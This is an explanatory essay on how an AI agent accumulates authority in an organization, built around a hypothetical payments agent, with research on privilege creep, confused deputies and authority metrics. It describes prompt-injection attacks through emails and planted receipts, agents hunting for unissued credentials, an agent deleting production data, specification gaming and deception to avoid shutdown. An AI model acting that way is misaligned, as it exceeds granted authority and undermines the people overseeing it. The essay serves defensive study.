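# Limiting how much authority one AI agent accumulates inside an organization

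## What it means for an AI agent to hold authority

An AI agent is a language model that has tools, credentials and a goal, and chooses its own actions to pursue that goal. Organizations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers' questions. Some agents are long-running, meaning they keep the same identity, memory or credentials across many tasks, over weeks or months. A long-running agent comes to have a role in an organization, much as an employee does. People send it work, other programs act on its output, and the systems it logs into accept its requests as legitimate. One agent can end up with more power over an organization than anyone there meant to give it. Computer security and accounting have old methods for limiting such power in people and ordinary programs, but how well those methods work for agents is a newer and less settled question.

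### The parts of a workplace agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes what happened, and plans again. The model's output is mostly text. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns that text into actions such as a database query or a payment instruction, and feeds the results back to the model. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails, which a fixed script can't do.

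The other parts determine how far the loop reaches. Tools are the operations the agent can call. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that identify it to other systems. Memory carries information from one task into the next. Some agents can also start helper agents for parts of a job, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries.

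Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. This payments agent can perform five routine office tasks: add a supplier to the company's records, enter an invoice, reconcile the accounts (check that the ledger and the bank statement agree), change a supplier's bank details, and release a payment.

An agent that can take only the second action does a typist's work. Each further action it can take lets it finish more of the job without waiting for somebody, which is the main reason to have an agent. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock notes that an agent given a single instruction to reconcile two ledgers may need databases, documents and spreadsheets, so its access may have to be broad, but only while the task lasts. Reid and colleagues found that firms tightly limit what customer-facing agents can do, which makes those agents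 less flexible in solving problems.

The six agencies firmly favor restriction. They hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the payments agent. Some companies that want the work done will not follow it literally, and they need a way to decide which of the five actions to hand over to the agent.

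The decision is harder with an agent than with a clerk or a conventional program because an agent may act in situations its task doesn't clearly cover. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how all three handle the same invoice workflow. Each processes an approved invoice without trouble. Then a document-signing subscription that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The clerk recognizes that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional program stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and pay for it. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so every technical check passes, but the company has still entered a contract that nobody authorized.

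### Permission, authority, capability and autonomy

A permission is a recorded right to perform one operation on one resource, such as writing to the suppliers table. Whoever holds it is a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person or an agent.

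Authority is broader than permission. It covers every outcome a principal can bring about, alone or with others, by any route the system allows. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but the rules let Alice talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. His authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as the access list, so it can't be determined from the list alone. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example on a mailing list for access-control specialists. A user has permission to invoke a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update.

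Real agents show the same gap between permission and authority. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a mode named Plan, intended for working out changes before anyone makes them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Plan blocks ordinary use of the built-in file editor. But the agent can still rewrite a file with a single command in the shell, the command line for giving instructions directly to the computer. It can also pass the edit to a helper that still has the editor. The agent has therefore lost a permission but no authority, because it can still change the same files. When Chen and colleagues compared Plan with OpenCode's ordinary Build mode, they found that the agent could achieve the same tested outcomes in both.

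An AI agent can lose a permission and still keep the authority that came with it. Suppose a company withdraws its payments agent's permission to change suppliers' bank details. The agent can still create a second supplier with nearly the same name and a different account, enter the invoice there, and release the payment. The money then goes to the wrong account, even though the original supplier's record is unchanged. To remove the authority, the company would also have to close that route and any others it had not thought of.

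A written instruction does not prevent an agent from taking an action. As Silverlock puts it, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Companies often put a line such as "never alter bank details" in the agent's prompt, and the line does influence what the agent does. But text that the agent reads later can influence it too, and the prompt never reaches the bank's systems, so they cannot enforce it.

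Capability, by contrast, is what the agent is technically able to do, given its model, tools and surroundings. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker but is forbidden to place one. Neither the agent's skill nor its job description expands what its principal has authorized. (The paper's term for what is authorized is "operational authority", which is closer to permission in Miller and Shapiro's terms. Older security papers also use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access.) More skill doesn't necessarily mean more power. A simple script that holds the payment key can empty a bank account that a far more capable model cannot access.

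Autonomy, finally, is how far an agent can decide and act independently. A payments agent that needs a manager's approval for every payment has less autonomy than one that can pay immediately, even if both do the same clerical work equally well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts agents into five levels of capability and treats the level as one factor in how much autonomy an organization allows. That seems right, since a very capable agent in a poorly protected payment system may warrant less autonomy than a mediocre one in a sandbox.

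*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the idea to several agents. An agent's effective autonomy includes its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence. If a purchasing agent orders from any supplier listed in the company's records, and the payments agent writes those records, then the payments agent's total may include the purchasing agent's orders. Parisel means this as a cautious upper estimate, because it counts what influence could make possible. A path of influence between two agents doesn't prove that one commands the other.

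### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege is a rule for limiting authority that comes from computer security and is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

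Separation of duties requires at least two principals to complete a sensitive task. The rule comes from bookkeeping, where the clerk who records a debt does not also sign the check, so theft takes two dishonest people instead of one. Security researchers adopted the rule for computers and have built formal models of it since the 1980s.

For AI agents, it matters whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, a difference Miller and Shapiro call enormous. Their example is a game of Solitaire, which needs only a window to draw in, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On an ordinary computer, it runs with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules. OpenCode's Plan mode has a visibly shorter list of permissions, but it still leaves the agent with much of its user's authority. A company that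 audits only the list will wrongly conclude that it has applied least privilege.

Parisel also objects that permissions can each be justified and still form a combination nobody would have approved. An agent may lack access to sensitive data but have the right to approve someone else's access to it. A review that checks each permission separately can miss this.

The payments agent breaks both rules. *The AI Agent Explosion Is Breaking PAM*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sets limits for a very similar agent (PAM is privileged access management, the control of powerful accounts). That agent may prepare transfer requests or reconcile invoices, but it should not create vendors, change account numbers, approve payments or release funds. Three of the payments agent's five actions are ones ISACA advises against. Reconciliation is harmless in ISACA's version, but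 it is a problem here because it should expose false payments, and an agent that also releases payments is checking its own work.

### Error, manipulation and misaligned aims

With all five actions, the payments agent can invent a supplier, enter a bill from it, pay the bill and mark the accounts as balanced. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary. Whether or not this agent is honest, its maximum completed effect is a payment to any account, for as much as the bank will allow.

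An agent can cause harm through ordinary mistakes. It may misplace a decimal point, confuse two suppliers with similar names, or pay the same invoice twice. People make these mistakes too, but usually more slowly and with more chances for a colleague to notice. Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, recounts an incident reported by the founder of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. In April 2026, a coding agent mistakenly deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The backups were lost too because the same agent had access to them. A limit on its authority could have prevented that loss, even if the mistake itself was unavoidable.

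Outsiders can manipulate an agent because it takes its instructions as text and also reads text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. An emailed invoice, for example, might include a line announcing new bank details and asking for payment today. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and starts modifying contracts and approving payments. No alert sounds, because the logged activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many to act for them. When a company gives an agent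 a permission, it may therefore also be giving that permission to anyone who manages to fool the agent.

The agent's own aims may also diverge from the company's. In the milder form, which researchers call specification gaming, the agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. The six agencies imagine an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. A real case followed within months. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News story about an AI assistant asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A payments agent with a target of zero overdue invoices might pay bills that the company disputes,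 or adjust the accounts until the dispute disappears.

An agent that secretly pursues a goal of its own is a more serious problem than the gym assistant, which was at least pursuing its user's goal. The agencies' guidance treats this as a real risk, noting that some AI systems have shown they can deceive strategically, including by misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown. Such an agent could use the power to reconcile its own accounts to hide what it had done.

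Taking actions away from the payments agent helps against all of this, up to the point where a person is doing the work again. The company might prefer to divide the actions among several agents. One could keep the supplier records, another could enter and reconcile invoices, and a third could release the money. On the organization chart, no single agent could then carry a false payment from start to finish. But all three might well run on the same model and read the same forged email, and the agent that releases payments might accept whatever the other two send it. The company still has to determine how much authority any one agent should hold, and whether dividing the rest among several reduces the risk or only makes the concentration of authority harder to see.

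## How authority builds up in a long-running agent

An agent rarely gets broad authority through a single decision. More often it starts with a narrow job and gains a little at a time, and each gain looks reasonable to whoever agrees to it. The payments agent might have reached its five actions like this:

| Month | What happens at the company | What the agent gains | Does its list of permissions show it? |
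|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent starts work, and a manager approves every payment | It enters invoices | Yes |
| March | The quarter-end accounts are late | It reconciles the accounts | Yes |
| May | A bank merger changes forty suppliers' account numbers | It changes bank details | Yes |
| July | A clerk goes on leave and lends the agent a login | It adds suppliers, and can do anything else the clerk could | No, only the clerk's list does |
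| August | A new purchasing agent may order from any supplier on record | It influences what the company buys | No |
| October | The clerk moves to another team | Only the agent knows how the exceptions work | No |
| November | The manager, who has not refused a payment since spring, stops approving them | It releases payments | Yes |

By December the agent can make a false payment from start to finish, though nobody proposed giving it that ability. Most of the steps add privileges, meaning permissions it can use. The August step creates a dependency, because another system now acts on what the agent writes. The October step adds reliance, the degree to which the company can't do or judge the work without the agent.

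### Permissions that outlast their task

The finance team intended to let the agent change bank details for only one weekend in May. The agent finished the work on Sunday, May 17, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the agent kept it for the remaining 228 days of the year. Security specialists call this privilege creep. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as authority that remains available after the last step that justified it.

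They measure the excess by counting. At each step *t* of a task, *A*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use and *P*ₜ is the set that the step needs. The exposure is the number of permissions in *A*ₜ but not in *P*ₜ, added up over all the steps:

exposure = Σₜ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

Suppose correcting a supplier's record takes three steps: read the supplier's letter, change the record, and send a confirmation. Each step needs its own permission. If the agent gets all three permissions at the start, then at every step it holds two it doesn't need, and the exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when it is needed but keeps it afterwards, the exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires with its step, the exposure is zero.

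Yu and colleagues replayed twelve simulated workflows under these policies. Granting permissions on demand halved the average exposure, from 26 to 13. But the agent still finished with an average of 5.5 leftover permissions, the same as an agent that received all the permissions its task needed up front. Timing grants carefully therefore doesn't reduce creep unless someone or something also revokes the permissions.

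A separate test showed the risk of leaving permissions in place after they are needed. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, was set up to read, draft, send and archive mail. After it sent the approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted instruction to send another to an outside address. The agent sent that second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed its legitimate work every time. The test was tiny, and the expiring policy relied on advance knowledge of what each step would need, which no real company has. Credentials that expire when a task ends are the nearest practical equivalent.

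People have little reason to withdraw a permission, because an extra one causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong, while a missing one stops the agent's work and quickly draws complaints. *Pincer* (2026), a proposal for software that learns a user's habits and answers permission requests for them, notes that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire. Agents that start afresh with each task avoid this buildup only because their permissions reset.

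Privilege creep is older than AI agents. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for granting access by role because nobody could redo an employee's permissions for every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

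Users of coding agents are quickly granting them more standing permissions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can save an "allow-rule" that lets certain commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% of users had allowed every command outright, but another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. Those users may well have thought they were granting something narrower.

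### Borrowed credentials

When the clerk goes on leave in July, the quickest way to keep processing new suppliers is to lend the agent the clerk's login. This gives the agent all of the clerk's permissions when it needs only one. The company's logs will also attribute the agent's actions to the clerk.

Parkinson and colleagues work through a similar case on GitHub. An agent that has to summarize the open issues of one project needs two read-only tools. If its user connects it with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every project the user can reach. Attackers can exploit this extra access. An instruction planted in a public project reportedly led one agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token restricted to reading the one project would have stopped the attack. But the user's next task might be to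 fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that might involve another project. Broad tokens persist partly because they spare users the trouble of changing the agent's permissions for each task.

Sometimes an agent finds credentials that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task. It began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for access. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, since the agent was trying to finish its user's job.

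Agents also pass credentials to their helpers. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation, points out that an agent handing over a subtask hands over authority as well as data. Someone must then decide whether the helper may widen its own access, pass it on, or keep it after the company revokes the original grant. If helpers can do these things by default, a compromised one can do damage far beyond its task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this among the main threats to systems of several agents.

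Suppose the payments agent starts a helper in July to chase missing receipts and gives it the clerk's login. If the company later shuts down the payments agent, the helper may keep running. Reid and colleagues call agents left running this way orphaned instances. They add that withdrawing permissions has to interrupt work already under way, because a system that checks permissions only at the start of a long task will let the task finish.

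### The confused deputy

An agent that has accumulated permissions is more useful to anyone who can trick it into using them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term "confused deputy" in its account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also contained the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, because the compiler had permission to write to that file even though the customer did not.

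The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare later added the license, so Hardy could find no faulty line. The license gave the compiler authority from the company in addition to the customer's, but the compiler had no way to specify which one it was using.

The payments agent has the same history. In January, a forged email announcing new bank details could do little, because the agent could only enter invoices. From May onward, the same email could redirect a supplier's next payment, even though the agent read its mail exactly as before. Anyone who found it safe against forged emails in January would have to test it again after every new permission, but companies don't usually think of a new permission as a change to the agent.

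*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that is allowed to access a resource and does so for a user who is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access might look it up. The agent has used its own rights where it should have used the employee's, even though the employee has not hidden anything or broken in.

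The path gets longer when several agents are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize an inbox of invoices, which only requires reading. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning the read-only limit, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that a stranger's email started the chain. Reid and colleagues explain that models make this easier because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. A finance agent will tend to treat another agent's message as a legitimate order.

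Hardy proposed fixing this by having the customer pass the compiler a reference that both named the output file and carried the customer's own right to write to it. The compiler would then never use its license on a customer's behalf. If the payments agent worked this way, a supplier's email would carry only the supplier's rights, which don't include editing the company's records. But a language model reads the manager's instructions and the supplier's email as one stretch of text, so software outside the model has to keep track of which authority belongs to whom.

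### Choosing the stronger tool

Leftover permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use broad permissions when narrow ones are enough. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios had a task and six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, or skip them by writing directly to the database. The narrow tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. These errors simulated ordinary friction. The agent then had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

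Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying a narrow one that was adequate in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the business scenarios, which include finance and are the closest to the payments agent's work, the rate ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the differences between models are probably more informative now than any single rate.

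The better models chose broad tools more often when narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that keeps to narrow tools in a demonstration, where everything works, may therefore switch to broad ones during an outage.

Trying another tool after an error was a reasonable response to the test's standard prompt, which invited the agent to "retry or try alternative tools" without mentioning permissions. But most real prompts don't mention permissions either. The measure also misses some unnecessary escalation. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, point out that it doesn't count a broad tool used after all three narrow ones have failed once, although a second call to any of them would have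 worked.

Yang and colleagues found that telling the agent to prefer minimal permissions helped, but less so once errors piled up. General safety training did not reliably carry over, so an agent that is good at refusing harmful requests can still use broader tools than an ordinary task needs. A method that taught two small models to refuse such requests reduced one model's use of broad tools from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

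Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool with its privilege level and reran the scenarios on eight models. The labels cut premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, a reduction of half. But they usually only delayed the use of broad tools until the agent had tried every narrow one. Combining the labels with an instruction worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the other 48.9%, the agent still used a broad tool or did not finish the task.

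For the payments agent, this behavior can turn a temporary permission into a permanent one. Suppose the supplier form returns an error in June, and the agent makes the correction through the access it kept from May, and nobody notices. Later, someone reviewing which permissions the agent uses sees this one in regular use and concludes that the agent needs it.

### Influence without permissions

When the purchasing agent arrives in August, the payments agent begins to affect what the company buys, although nobody has changed its permissions.

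Parisel finds such links by comparing permissions across agents. If one agent can write to a place that another can read, the writer may be able to influence the reader. A reviewer who checks one agent at a time will miss this, since "write supplier records" and "read supplier records" both look harmless alone. Parisel treats direct messages between agents as influence in both directions, even if tasks flow only one way, because an agent that assigns a task also reads the result, which may contain instructions. These links all add to the payments agent's effective autonomy.

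Other systems may also wait for the agent's output. If the warehouse doesn't accept a delivery until the payments agent has matched the invoice, the agent can hold up the delivery by doing nothing, and no list of permissions will show that it has this power. The company may not think of the match as an approval, because someone in the warehouse may have started using it as a convenient sign that an invoice was in order.

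Parisel's theory uses an illustrative company to show how such influence can arise, but it doesn't measure how often it does. Each system that comes to depend on the agent makes the agent's privileges harder to take back. If the company withdrew the agent's access to the supplier records in December, both purchasing and payments would suffer, and the people in purchasing would object.

In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security vendor Illumio, describes companies in this position. He says they struggle to set a new agent's limits in advance and don't want to interfere with a process that is working. So they put off restricting the agent until they know it better, "but that day rarely comes". Nandakumara has a commercial interest in companies taking the problem seriously, but his account fits how the payments agent came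 to keep its permissions.

### Who really decides

Until November, the manager approves every payment, so formally the manager decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the options does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, provided their interests don't differ too much. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

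Their model makes this precise. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. The superior's best option is worth *B*. The option the subordinate prefers is worth α*B* to the superior on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Learning takes effort, at a cost *g*(*E*). The superior's expected payoff is:

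*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

The *EB* term covers the cases where the superior knows enough to choose. The middle term covers the cases where only the subordinate knows enough, and the superior approves what the subordinate suggests. Going from never informed to always informed is therefore worth *B*(1 − *e*α) to the superior, before subtracting the cost of the effort.

That value shrinks as the subordinate improves. Suppose that in January the payments agent understands 60% of its cases (*e* = 0.6) and its proposals capture 80% of the possible value (α = 0.8). Being informed is then worth 0.52*B* to the manager. If by autumn the figures are 98% and 95%, it is worth only about 0.07*B*, and reading every invoice is no longer worth the manager's time. These figures are invented, but they show that a manager can have good reasons to stop checking. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions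 that shift real authority downward, including an overloaded superior and urgent decisions, both of which are common in an accounts department at the end of the month.

However, the conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the subordinate's favorite option usually still does the superior some good. A payment the agent proposes because of a forged email does the company no good. The manager also has to estimate *e* and α from experience, and a manager who has stopped checking won't find out if either has fallen.

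Approval records from coding agents largely match the model's predictions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention. By August it was reporting 97%. A high rate doesn't prove inattention by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which is stronger evidence, since it shows that people evidently do read proposals when they are substantial and infrequent.

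Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The study may overstate how careless people are at work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to protect and Anthropic used the results to justify making the checker the default. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since each tester saw only one dangerous command and the fastest clickers would get there soonest. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, people would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

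Software that takes over the approvals can make a related mistake. Anthropic reported in its March post that an earlier version of its checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of these misses, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In some cases it treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent.

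The approval figures don't measure deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from no longer practicing a task. A tester who overlooks the fifty-first prompt still knows what a dangerous command looks like. In the payments office, the worry is that knowledge will be lost over months. By October, the clerk who once entered invoices by hand has moved to another team, and nobody left remembers that one supplier bills twice in December or why another has two bank accounts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, becoming informed now takes more effort, so the manager will choose to be informed even less often. How quickly this happens to people who supervise AI agents is uncertain.

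In November the manager stops approving payments, which removes the last point at which a person could reject one. This is the largest formal grant of authority that year, but it changes little on an ordinary day because the agent has been making the decisions since spring.

### What companies report

Many companies seem to have taken the manager's November step. In October 2026, Zorz reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place. When asked to pick their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do.

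*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by Enterprise Management Associates, a firm that sells IT research and consulting, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. *AI Agent Risks* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news story about the survey, gives the sample as 202 technology and security executives at large companies. According to the summary, about 94% were confident that their agents did not exceed the permissions they needed, but only 32.7% had applied least privilege. About 29% reported an overstep that had a measurable effect.

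Syskit, which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365, looked at companies that run AI agents there and found that only 43% had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*).

Companies that sell security products or advice benefit when such numbers are alarming, and the respondents were describing their own employers from memory. An agent can also act "beyond its intended scope" without exceeding its permissions, and the questions don't separate the two. The payments agent had a valid permission for every change it made to bank details after May 17. An executive could count those changes as oversteps or as normal work, depending on whether anyone remembered that the permission was meant for one weekend.

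Agents could also be overstepping more often than the surveys suggest, because companies that can't trace their agents' actions will probably miss some oversteps. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents claimed they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

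## Measuring how concentrated authority is

By December the payments agent can do more than anyone decided to allow, but it is hard to say how much more. Counting permissions is a poor guide, as OpenCode's Plan mode showed. An agent's single permission to release money would matter more than forty permissions to read reports.

Better measures assess the results an agent can bring about, how widely its influence spreads through the company, or how hard it would be to replace. They can give different readings for the same change. For example, if the company starts a second copy of its payments agent, a standard index of concentration can fall by 40%, even though each copy can do everything the original could.

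### Who is necessary for each outcome

AuthorityLens, the framework that Chen and colleagues proposed in September 2026, starts from a declared list of outcomes, which are results in the world, such as a payment reaching a supplier's account. Each entry specifies the starting conditions and what counts as finished. In their list for coding agents, replacing a credential counts only when the new one works and the old one has stopped working. Any tool or command that achieves the outcome counts, so an agent that loses one of two ways to achieve it doesn't appear to have less authority.

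For each outcome, the auditor then looks for minimal sufficient groups, which are sets of principals that can bring about the outcome but couldn't if any member were removed. If the payments agent can release money without help, it forms a group of one. The agent and its manager could also release the money together, but they aren't a minimal group, because the agent doesn't need the manager. If the bank refuses every payment that the manager hasn't approved, the smallest group has two members.

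A principal belongs to a group only if it has to act, or make a fresh decision, for that outcome. Having granted access earlier does not count. The clerk who lent the agent a login in July is therefore in none of the groups, and the agent counts as adding suppliers alone. The auditor also has to consider every state that the current settings allow. If the bank waives approval whenever the manager is on vacation, releasing a payment counts as taking one principal, even if the manager is away for only two weeks a year.

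Three measures follow from the groups:

- System authority, *v*, is the share of listed outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
- Authority separation, *m*, is the average number of principals needed. The auditor takes the size of the smallest group for each reachable outcome and averages those sizes.
- Principal authority, *a*, is a score for each principal. For each outcome, the auditor finds the smallest minimal group that includes the principal. The principal earns 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if the group has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if no minimal group includes it. The score is the average over the whole list.

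With *n* outcomes on the list, and *d*(*p*, *x*) for the size of the smallest minimal group for outcome *x* that includes principal *p*, the score is:

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σₓ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

Only a principal's smallest group counts because a principal that can act alone in some circumstances has that power, no matter how many other routes require review. Averaging over all its groups would also require knowing how often each circumstance arises, which the audit doesn't establish.

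A control therefore changes these scores only if the agent cannot bypass it. Suppose the company builds a payment form that requires the manager's approval but leaves open the agent's direct connection to the bank. The agent still scores 1 for releasing a payment and the manager scores 0, because the agent can pay without using the form. To lower the agent's score, the company has to close or guard every route by which the agent can pay alone.

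### Adding a reviewer and adding a clone

In this example, the outcomes are the payments agent's five actions. In December the agent can carry out all five alone, so *v*, *m* and its own score *a* are all 1.

The company then requires a reviewer to approve every change of bank details and every payment. The agent can still add suppliers, enter invoices and reconcile the accounts by itself. The average number of principals rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.4. The agent's score falls to (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.8, and the reviewer scores (½ + ½)/5 = 0.2. System authority stays at 1 because all five kinds of work still get done. The company can no longer change bank details or make payments without the reviewer. Chen and colleagues call adding a necessary principal in this way authority separation.

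Next, invoices pile up, so the company starts a clone of the agent with the same credentials and rules. The clone scores 0.8, while *v* stays at 1, *m* at 1.4, the agent at 0.8 and the reviewer at 0.2. This is authority replication, which adds an agent that can do alone what another agent could already do alone. The reviewer and the clone would each add one box to an organization chart, but only the reviewer makes a false payment harder, because the clone gives an attacker a second agent to fool.

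The scores add up to 1 after the first change and to 1.8 after the second. The totals differ by design, because Chen and colleagues treat authority as a capacity, not as a fixed sum that principals divide among themselves. Giving a second principal the authority to do something doesn't reduce the first principal's authority to do it.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Each product has several modes, and Gemini CLI can add a second model that reviews actions, so there were thirteen configurations. The list had 599 outcomes, including reading a private file, granting access, deploying software and changing business records. For each configuration, the researchers read the source code to find which principals existed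 and what could stop them, and ran the operations in simulated environments with made-up data and credentials. The table shows ten of the thirteen configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable (of 599) | Reachable by one principal | *m* | Main agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask (user reviews) | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Auto (model reviews) | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
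| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 | 0.121 |

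Switching Codex from Ask mode to Full Access adds only two possible outcomes, but it removes the need for the user's approval. In Ask mode, the agent can bring about 53% of the outcomes alone and needs the user's approval for nearly all the others. In Full Access, it can bring about 100% alone. A company that compared only what the system could do in each mode would see almost no difference.

OpenCode's Plan and Build modes match on every outcome, and so do their helper agents. The Explore helper's job is to look through code, yet it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. The user scores zero in both modes. OpenCode sometimes asks the user for permission, but each of the 537 outcomes the agent can reach has at least one route that doesn't require asking.

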